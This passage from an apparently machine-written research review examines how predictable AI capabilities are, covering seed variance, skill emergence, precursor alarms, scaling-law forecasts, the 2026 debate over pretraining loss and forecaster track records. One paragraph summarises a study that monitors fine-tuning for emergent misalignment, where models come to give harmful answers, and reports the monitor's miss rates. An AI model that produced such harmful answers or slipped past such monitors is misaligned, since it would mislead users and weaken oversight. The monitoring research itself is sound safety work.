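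The example also shows a limit that better forecasting can't remove. Even someone who knew all three probabilities exactly could do no better than chance at predicting whether the medium model would learn the skill. If there were 100 such skills, each with an independent 50% chance, the forecaster could predict that about 50 would appear, give or take 5, but not which ones. This problem affects even capabilities that evaluators already have tests for, so it is separate from the problem of failing to imagine a capability.

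### Eighty restarts of a language model

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They took finished models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights and replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values. Then they trained all the weights further. The training text was a mix of news articles and practice questions for MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark. They report 80 restarts for each mix, though their appendix gives 20 for the larger model. The 0.5-billion-weight model did as follows:

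| Share of exam questions in the training text | MMLU scores across restarts |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or more |
| 20% or more | All around 25% or more |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a score near zero means the model wasn't producing valid answers. With 10% exam questions, the models in the upper cluster had relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, and some had also recovered a little knowledge. The larger model's restarts all scored around 25% or more at that share, and split into two clusters only at lower shares.

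At 10% exam questions, the smaller model's loss on MMLU also split into clusters, and a statistical test indicated that a single cluster was very unlikely (p < 0.001). The distribution of its training loss across the 80 restarts had a single smooth peak, so a developer who watched only the training loss could not have told which restarts had failed.

This is the closest Zhao and colleagues come to a realistic language model, but it is still not very close. The restarts shared nearly all their starting weights, which probably reduced the differences between them. But putting random values into a finished model and training it briefly may create an obstacle that ordinary training doesn't have. The skill is also shallow, because the clusters mainly separate models that can follow the answer format from those that can't.

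In a third experiment, small models trained from scratch, with 80 seeds per setting, had to turn sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front, but a plausible wrong rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". Most models with three layers scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent, but which rule they followed still depended on chance. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

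### Why average scores look steadier

Repeated runs of larger models have mostly shown less variation than this. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-weight models that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation of the models' scores was below one percentage point on every benchmark except the two with the fewest questions.

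However, those models hadn't reached the stage at which a jump might have separated their scores. After 210 billion tokens, they averaged 25.9% on standard MMLU, barely above guessing. They averaged 37.5% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead of the letters A to D, so they had some of the knowledge before they could use the multiple-choice format. Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-weight model for longer, and its performance on standard MMLU jumped at about 800 billion tokens, whether measured by accuracy or by a continuous score. They trained it only once, so nobody knows whether a run with another seed would have jumped at, say, 600 billion or 1,000 billion tokens.

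Two runs can also get the same average score while answering different questions correctly. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of repeats. It adds new seeds to the Pythia family to make ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was consistent across seeds, apart from two runs at the largest size whose loss had spiked during training. Individual answers varied much more. On two science tests, runs of the same size agreed at only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

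*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives a milder example. The average score over a range of tasks varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, while the score on a grammar benchmark varied by 1.6 points.

Some evidence suggests that chance matters less as models grow. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The larger models became more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones never did. However, the models agreed less on rare words than on common ones, and a specialised skill may depend on rare words.

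### Skills that arrive at different steps

Baherwani and colleagues used ten seeds at each of the same five Pythia sizes to find out when particular skills appear. One of their prompts lists the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, so the model should predict 9. They counted the skill as present once 9 was the most probable next token.

All ten runs at 160 million weights and all ten at 410 million had learned this by the end of training, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Runs of the same size that did learn it did so at very different steps, though larger models were faster on average. The researchers found similar variation on other simple tasks, such as continuing a numbered list. The ability to work out who receives something in a sentence was often missing in most runs, even in models with over 100 million weights.

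These results fit the steady averages from the same family of models. Van der Wal and colleagues describe a common phase of early learning between about 1,000 and 10,000 steps, which is long enough for one run to learn a skill several thousand steps before another.

The gains depended on attention patterns, the weights each attention head gives to the current token and earlier tokens. In the counting task, the model needed both a head that learned to attend to the previous token and another that learned to find the matching place in the first sequence.

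When the researchers copied the patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the first checkpoint that had the skill into the one just before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the missing skill. It must therefore already have had most of the other machinery that the task required, but an ordinary test would have found no sign of this because the checkpoint gave the right answer almost no probability.

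Experiments on artificial tasks suggest why the timing is random. At first, a model's attention heads spread their attention almost evenly, and the model makes little progress until some of them find the few positions that matter. On one task, models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps, but mastered it in under 1,000 when the researchers pushed the heads towards the right positions. Models with more heads also learned faster, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately. If each head had an independent 5% chance of finding the right pattern in a given period, a model with 8 heads would have a 34% chance of finding it in that period, and one with 32 heads would have an 81% chance. That would explain why larger models learn earlier on average but the timing of any single run remains uncertain.

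However, the main results on Pythia come from single prompts, and the researchers found that a model could start solving different examples of the same task at different training steps. The step at which a model appears to learn to copy therefore depends partly on which example the evaluator uses.

### Forecasting a skill from an earlier change

A result that depends on chance before training may become predictable once training is under way. Howe (2026) tested this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* using induction, the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. For example, after "A B … A", a model with this ability predicts B.

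Induction is a good test case because researchers know how models do it. First, a previous-token head marks each token with the one before it, so in the sequence "A B", B is marked as "preceded by A". When A appears again, an induction head finds a token with that mark and copies it. Induction tends to appear abruptly. In the models that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, it formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and the models' use of context improved sharply at the same time.

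Its timing is partly predictable even before training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of tokens $N$ at which induction heads start to form:

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Here $B$ is the number of sequences in each training step and $C$ is the length of each sequence in tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and three seeds gave similar results. Model size made no significant difference, which differs from the pattern Baherwani and colleagues found on their tasks.

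For Pythia's settings (1,024 sequences of about 2,048 tokens per batch), the formula predicts that induction appears after about 0.8 billion tokens. Howe found it still absent from Pythia models at 1.07 billion tokens and present at about 2.1 billion. The formula is a decent guide to when a known skill appears, but it gives the same estimate for every seed.

Howe wanted to predict the differences between seeds. Howe trained 30 two-layer models with identical settings on an artificial language in which sequences often repeated. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. For each model, Howe raised an alarm when a previous-token head reached a set strength. The order of the alarms had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the order in which the models acquired induction, where 1 would be a perfect match. The alarms came a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15% of training.

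A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight to give it the best chance. But its median lead time was only 50 steps, so in practice it detected the skill only as the skill appeared.

Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the skill appeared within that window in all 15 remaining runs. Without the alarm, a forecaster would have known only that the skill would appear somewhere in a range of 1,750 steps. Howe then tested the same rule, unchanged, on new models. It was right in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

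The fixed lead of 975 steps did not hold in general. Halving the learning rate (the size of the adjustments that training makes) more than doubled it, as did halving the number of sequences per step. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time to induction, so Howe switched to a proportional rule:

$$t_{\text{skill}} \approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

This rule was right in 5 of 5 runs at a learning rate that Howe hadn't tried before.

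### Alarms without a skill

A forecast must also avoid predicting a skill that won't develop. Howe tested this in runs where induction could not develop, either because all repetition had been removed from the training data (10 runs) or because the model had only one layer (5 runs). None of these runs produced a false alarm. This was an easy test, though, because without repetition the previous-token head never formed either.

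Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which a previous-token head is useful even without induction, because the previous token helps determine the next one. In this language, the alarm went off in all 10 runs in which induction was impossible. Howe fixed this by also requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same moment. The combined rule gave no false alarms in those 10 runs, and it perfectly ranked 10 other runs in which the model did learn induction, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

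Over the whole project, the combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 runs where induction was blocked. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9% (a 95% upper bound). Designing the rule also depended on knowing what else induction's precursor is useful for, and a developer might not know this for a less familiar capability.

All 30 of Howe's main runs learned induction, and the only runs that didn't were designed to make it impossible. The experiment therefore shows that a precursor can predict *when* a skill will arrive. It doesn't show that a precursor can distinguish runs that will learn a skill from runs that could learn it but won't, which is the question that matters most after Zhao and colleagues' results. Howe's separate work on modular arithmetic gives some reason to doubt that it can. Some runs that never learned the skill showed more signs of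 progress than successful runs did before learning it, and no forecasting rule could keep false alarms down to 5%.

### From small models to frontier models

The conclusion that applies most securely to frontier models is that one training run isn't enough to tell how much chance contributed to a model's skills. The size of that contribution in frontier models is unknown. Larger models were usually more reliable in these experiments, so a frontier model probably learns simple skills whatever its seed. But a new capability is by definition one that the previous model lacked, and the odds of learning such a capability are the most likely to be somewhere between 0% and 100%. Chance could therefore matter little for most of what a frontier model can do and still matter for the capabilities that evaluators are trying to anticipate.

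Repeating small runs can help with those capabilities if there are enough repeats. If a skill has a 10% chance of appearing in a small model, there is a 35% chance that none of ten runs will show it, and a developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Seeing it would give the developer some warning that the skill is within reach before the typical model has it. It would also be sensible for developers to rerun safety tests whenever they retrain a model with a new seed, even if nothing else has changed.

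Precursors are harder to transfer. In three models with about a billion weights, Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, could identify two-thirds of the final induction heads within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. A frontier developer gains little from forecasting a skill that appears so early and that every large model acquires. The heads also changed during training, and the set that first performed induction overlapped with the final set by only about a third. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that different seeds of the smallest Pythia model progressed similarly in distinguishing the meanings of ambiguous words, but that the key heads were in different layers. A monitor would have to search the whole model for a type of change, as Howe's did within the early layers, rather than watch particular heads.

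Developers can monitor the internal activity of larger models during fine-tuning. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights on data such as risky financial advice, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. Their monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm at or before the checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the danger threshold. Because that count includes alarms raised at the crossing itself, the result is better evidence that the monitor can detect the behaviour with little compute than that it can give early warning. The researchers also caution that the monitor may need recalibrating if the training method changes.

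Frontier developers would most like a warning signal that doesn't require them to name the capability first. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes measuring how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. The models tested had at most about 1.5 million weights. On a command-translation task, performance on new examples suddenly improved in 12 runs, and the measure rose beforehand in 11 of them. Even if it worked in much larger models, such a signal would show that something was about to change without showing what. Howe tried another signal of this general kind, which at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a follow-up test it produced false alarms, and it turned out to have been responding largely to changes the experimenter had made to the training.

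Howe's method for a capability that someone has named is to find its precursor, calibrate the alarm on repeated runs, and check the alarm against runs in which the capability can't develop. A frontier developer usually has one run and no version of it in which the capability is blocked, and nobody knows a precursor for most dangerous capabilities.

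## Predictions checked against later, larger models

Researchers can use small models to predict how a larger one will perform, then compare the prediction with the larger model's results once it has been trained. Some train the larger model themselves. Others take published results, set aside those for the newest models, and check whether they could have predicted them from the older ones. Both tests bear more directly on DSIT's claim than small repeated runs do, because they involve larger models and the benchmarks people use.

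### From compute to loss, and from loss to test scores

Most of these forecasts take two steps. The forecaster predicts the large model's loss from the compute that will go into it, and then predicts its test score from that loss. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, wrote a formula for each step. For models with a fixed ratio of training text to weights, these are

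$$L(C) = E + \lambda C^{-\eta}, \qquad \mathrm{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

where $C$ is compute, $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and $\mathrm{Err}$ is the share of questions the model gets wrong. The forecaster fits the other constants to small models. A very poor model has an error close to $\epsilon$, and the error drops as the loss drops. If $\epsilon$ and $k$ are both 1 and $\gamma$ is the answer length $m$, the second formula gives the exact-match score $p^m$ from earlier. Gadre and colleagues let the data determine all three constants instead.

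Mistakes in the first step carry over into the second. If the predicted loss is off by a small amount $\delta$, the predicted error is off by about $\gamma(\epsilon - \mathrm{Err})\,\delta$, which grows as the model improves on guessing.

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion weights, on three public collections of text. They predicted the loss of their two most compute-intensive RedPajama runs to within 0.7%, using small runs that took 300 times less compute. Test scores were harder to predict. They required small runs with a twentieth of the large model's compute, and accuracy varied with what was being predicted. The table gives the relative error of the forecasts for the 6.9-billion-weight models, which is the difference between the predicted and true error rates divided by the true error rate.

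| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.94% |

If a model gets 30% of HellaSwag's questions wrong, a relative error of 80% puts the forecast off by 24 percentage points. A relative error of 0.05% on the average is a miss of about a hundredth of a percentage point. The 0.05% figure is partly luck, since the same method missed by 2.94% with different training text and by 3.6% for a smaller model that trained for longer. It also depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. When the researchers left out the one with 1.4 billion weights, the error rose to 10.64%.

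The choice of tests matters more for new capabilities. Gadre and colleagues kept a test in the main average only if some model with 154 million weights scored at least 10 points above chance on it. This is a sensible way to avoid measuring noise, but it excludes any capability that small models lack. They report that adding tests like MMLU, on which their models scored close to chance, did not invalidate the result. But an unexpected result on one test would hardly move an average over dozens.

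The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the success rate itself. The forecast was very close for the group OpenAI plotted and nearly as good for the others, except the group of easiest problems, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

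These successes show that "cannot" is too strong for some capabilities. But OpenAI already had the test, and it could extrapolate only once smaller models occasionally solved a problem. The same report also describes a trend that did not continue. On hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its expected value rather than its outcome, several earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

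### Tasks that leave the curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the models of Gadre and colleagues and looked at all 46 tasks in that study one by one. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly enough for a straight line to fit after a simple transformation of the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- Inverse: the score gets worse as the loss improves.
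- Nonmonotonic: the score changes direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- Noisy: the score improves overall, but the results scatter too widely to support a forecast.
- Trendless: the score has no visible relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: the score stays flat and then rises steeply along an S-shaped curve.

Breakthrough tasks are the worrying ones for safety testing because, while their scores are flat, they look the same as tasks with no trend. A forecaster can't tell whether scores will rise, let alone when.

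The 39% is compatible with an accurate forecast of the average, because errors on single tasks partly cancel. It shouldn't be read as a rate for frontier models, though, because none of the models tested had more than 6.9 billion weights, and some of the trendless tasks may have been too hard for them. A second comparison, with a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, supports this suspicion. Lourie and colleagues found that three of the ten tasks they compared scaled differently in the two studies. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend over the wide range of losses in the older study, but looked trendless in the newer one because its models covered too narrow a range. Performance on Commonsense QA went up and down in the older study and followed a clean line in the newer one. The two studies differed in details such as question format and the number of answer choices.

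Forecasts can also depend on the text researchers use to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, which is filtered English web text, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mix. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, both groups' scores followed the same line when plotted against loss on C4 text. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared to do much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models appeared to do better at a given loss on C4 text, while the C4 models appeared to do better at a given loss on code.

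The ranking of two models can change depending on which text is used to measure their loss, even if the models and their test scores stay the same. In a made-up example, two models both score 60% on a test and have a loss of 3.0 on English text. One was trained on a lot of code and has a loss of 1.5 on code, while the other was trained on little code and has a loss of 2.5. A chart of test score against English loss puts them at the same point. On a chart against code loss, the model trained on little code reaches 60% at a much higher loss, so it looks more capable for its loss. A developer who used that chart to choose training text for a larger model could easily choose the wrong text.

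Lourie and colleagues caution that both sets of results came from other people's projects, which may share unnoticed biases. They also note that the study shows these forecasts are unreliable "under current practice", so better ways of measuring and fitting could improve them.

### When equal loss means equal ability

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that small models look erratic mostly because researchers tune their hyperparameters badly. These are settings, such as the learning rate, that are chosen before training. The researchers trained models of 4 to 34 million weights and tried to predict the loss of one with 268 million. With 4 random combinations of settings per model size, they could see no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clearly visible but its forecast was poor, and with 256 the forecast was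 accurate. Larger models were easier to tune. The share of combinations that came close to the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million.

Good tuning did not make long-range forecasts safe. The researchers fitted the same formula several times to separate samples of 128 runs at each size. The curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, because the estimates of $E$ varied wildly. Two invented fits show how quickly this happens, with compute measured in multiples of the smallest run:

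| Compute | $1.5 + 2.5\,C^{-0.10}$ | $2.0 + 2.0\,C^{-0.13}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| 100 | 3.08 | 3.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.13 | 2.33 |

These curves are hard to tell apart with runs up to 100, but at a million times the compute they differ by 0.2. The researchers ran into this problem when comparing two language model designs. The design that was worse at every size they had tested appeared to overtake the other eventually if they let each design have its own $E$, but never did if they assumed a common $E$.

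*Small-Scale Experiments* also explains when loss is a guide to capability, based on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. They found that models trained on the same data to the same pre-training loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, design or hyperparameters. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 experiments agreed on a few easy tests, where both designs fell on one line. If the developer changes the data, the correspondence breaks, and the paper says that small experiments then have limited ability to predict large-scale results.

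The correspondence between loss and capabilities is still useful to evaluators. If a developer retrains a model on the same data with a better design and gets the same loss, a test suite written for the old model should cover the new one fairly well, at least before post-training. But a new frontier model usually reaches a lower loss than any earlier model. Evaluators can then expect all models at that loss to share certain capabilities, but they can't tell from the correspondence which ones.

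### Forecasts from other people's models

Outsiders rarely know a frontier model's loss, so they work from public information such as compute, release dates and scores on other tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses existing public results and about 2,400 newly evaluated models to estimate the score that the best models reach after post-training for a given amount of pre-training compute. It fits a curve relating compute to this score on earlier generations of models and checks it on later ones. The curve fit the later models reasonably well on most tasks, except in mathematical reasoning, where the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising from one generation to the next, so a curve fitted to older models would have been too low.

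In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast how well AI agents would perform by a specific date. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The researchers tried six forecasting methods on 38 older models. They then used a two-step method that takes a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head contests judged by people, and takes that rating to predict its benchmark score. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, they forecast that by the start of 2026 a simple agent would solve 54% and the best agent 87%.

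By the end of 2025, Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI 80.0% for GPT-5.2. The forecast for the best agent was about six points too high, a good result for a prediction made a year ahead. The forecast for a simple agent was about 20 points too low, since the best models solved around 74% with the minimal agent that the benchmark's maintainers use. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate agents, but it was about 7. They had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored recent progress in letting models use more computing power when they answer.

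The mistake about simple agents matters because evaluators often test with modest tools and assume that a determined user could get much more out of the model. For this benchmark, that assumption would have been about right in early 2025 but would have greatly overestimated the difference a year later. Neither forecast concerned a new kind of capability, since models could already fix some software problems when the researchers made them.

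### The 2026 proposal to use loss as a yardstick

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Outsiders had never had such figures for a frontier developer. The paper argued that developers should adopt perplexity as a common measure of progress and a basis for shared safety standards. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, and the published figures were measured on internal code that it kept out of training.

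*OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据* (Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level of loss. The middle column converts the loss $L$ into $e^{-L}$, the typical probability the model gave to the correct token.

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
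| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Transformative skill in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New capabilities that nobody can yet name |

The last row is a forecast by Pachocki, who expects new capabilities at that level and says that people don't yet have tests for them. A developer that has tracked its models' loss for at least seven years is thus fairly confident that new capabilities will appear but doesn't know which ones. DSIT wrote something similar in 2023.

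The other rows describe what happened after OpenAI had trained the models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's coding scores is a partial counterexample, but the claim seems right for the more dramatic rows. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 does not look like the difference between a competent chatbot and a system that solves problems mathematicians have worked on for years. Yang reports that Pachocki acknowledges part of the difficulty, which is that no one knows the lowest possible loss on a given text, and small improvements may bring large gains in ability as models get near it.

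Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of an influential 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting a model's strength at the end of pre-training. But pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

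Kaplan supported this with scores on an internal index that combines many measures of capability. The following figures come from the Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. The Rupture Brief gives the same figures for GPT-4o and o1.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
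| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used much more reinforcement learning for o1 and o3 than for GPT-4o. Both models scored 15 to 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with practically no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than all three but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 likewise had almost the same loss as one another but scored 130, 133 and 140. A forecaster who predicted every model's loss perfectly and ranked the models by it would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above o3.

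Kaplan made two further objections, both to limits on pre-training loss rather than to forecasts. Developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train or how they format the test text. A limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Loss values can't be compared between labs, because each lab measures loss on its own code, but the slopes of their curves can be.

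This exchange narrows what can be claimed for the two-step method. It works best for a model that has just finished pre-training, which users almost never see. Gadre and colleagues said in 2024 that they did not consider post-training, an omission that is much more serious in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

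### Whether the loss itself has stayed predictable

The decline in pretraining loss, which was supposed to be the dependable part of the forecast, sped up in February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the change, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the old rate and takes about eleven months at the new one.

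An ordinary scaling law predicts the opposite of a speed-up. If compute grows at a steady rate $g$, so that $C = C_0 e^{gt}$, the first formula above becomes

$$L(t) - E = \lambda C_0^{-\eta}\, e^{-\eta g t}$$

and the loss falls by less each year as it approaches $E$. A sudden acceleration means that compute began to grow much faster, or that OpenAI changed its methods or data enough to put its models on a different curve, or some of both. The published chart can't settle which. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that it shows loss against date and would be more informative with training compute on the horizontal axis.

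The acceleration may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, and that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions, so the loss per token can rise even if the model predicts the text equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 may not be real. This change would not explain a bend in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. The new slope is also a weak basis for forecasts, because there is less than a year of data after the bend and Cotra and Denain located it with hindsight.

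Whether loss is still predictable depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone inside OpenAI, with a fixed method and a known budget, can probably still predict the loss of the next run quite well, and nothing in the published figures suggests otherwise. But an outsider who extrapolated the trend from 2022 to 2025 would have been badly wrong by the autumn of 2026, because predicting loss by date requires predicting how much a company will spend and what its researchers will invent, which scaling laws don't cover. Invention may come to matter more than spending. Yang reports that Pachocki thinks an avalanche of basic advances in pre-training could come as early as 2027, as AI systems contribute ideas.

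Evaluators who plan around loss would do better to schedule their work by loss than by date. At the new rate, OpenAI has about five months after its models reach a loss of 0.76 to get tests ready before they reach 0.70, compared with nearly three years at the old rate.

### How human forecasters did

Other trends have changed in the same way. METR has revised the seven-month doubling time for task length, mentioned earlier, to about three and a half months for recent models (*METR Time Horizons*). Its original report raised the possibility of a faster trend, but only six data points supported it. If systems can handle one-hour tasks today, in two years they would handle 11-hour tasks at the old rate and about 116-hour tasks at the new one.

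Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several curves on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicted data not used to fit it. Progress on three of the four measures had accelerated relative to a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The best fit for those three was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds that the faster trend in Epoch's index of 37 benchmarks began in early 2024, when people were saying that progress from pre-training had stalled. Progress was fairly regular along each line, but forecasters did not know in advance that developers would move from one line to another. The forecasts of mathematical scores from older models and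 of loss by date failed for the same reason.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most about AI progress, had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. The experts that Bengio and colleagues cited had given even odds of a score of 75% by 2030.

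Part of the forecasting error on FrontierMath comes from the choice of curve. The best systems scored about 2% in November 2024, and GPT-5 scored about 25% in August 2025. A straight line through those two points reaches 58% in September 2026. An S-shaped curve, on which the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor each month, reaches 95% by the same month. This comparison deserves little weight, since two points can't determine which curve to use and it is easy to choose the right one afterwards. But it shows that a forecaster with all the relevant data, who knew exactly which capability to watch, could still have been off by dozens of percentage points after choosing a reasonable curve.

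All of these errors concern when a capability would arrive or how strong it would be by a given date. They are large, and almost all underestimate progress, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a suite to stay difficult. A developer that expected a score of 32% at the end of 2026 would have seen no reason to hurry to commission harder problems. Evaluators who kept running the existing questions, however, saw the scores climb.

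The forecasting record provides much less evidence about *which* capabilities appear, because forecasts are scored only on questions that somebody thought to ask. A capability that nobody named can't appear in Todd's tally or in a backtest, however important it turns out to be. People had named and written tests for most of the abilities that made news in 2026, such as research mathematics, finding security flaws and long programming jobs, years earlier, but this doesn't establish that such surprises are rare. To measure errors of this kind, researchers would have to ask forecasters for an open-ended list of new capabilities before a training run and compare it with what users had found a year after release.

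## Tests of one model before and after further training

Models that differ in several ways are hard to compare. Researchers can avoid most of this difficulty by testing one model, making a single addition, and testing it again. Any difference in score then comes from the addition or from chance. The addition may be further training, which changes the model's weights, or something that leaves them unchanged, such as a better prompt, a new tool or more computation.

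A higher score doesn't always mean a new skill. In the Qwen2.5 restarts described earlier, most of the difference in scores came from whether a model could follow the answer format.

### How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model

Fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good responses. The model learns to predict each response token by token, as in pre-training. It can learn things this way that it would never have produced itself, as long as a person or another model can write them. Training on a stronger model's responses is called distillation.

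Reinforcement learning doesn't need model answers. For mathematics and programming, developers usually use a version with automatic checking:

1. The model writes several responses to the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program checks each response and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that problem.
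4. It adjusts the weights so that the better responses become more probable and the worse ones less probable.

Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO, which scores response $i$ as

$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

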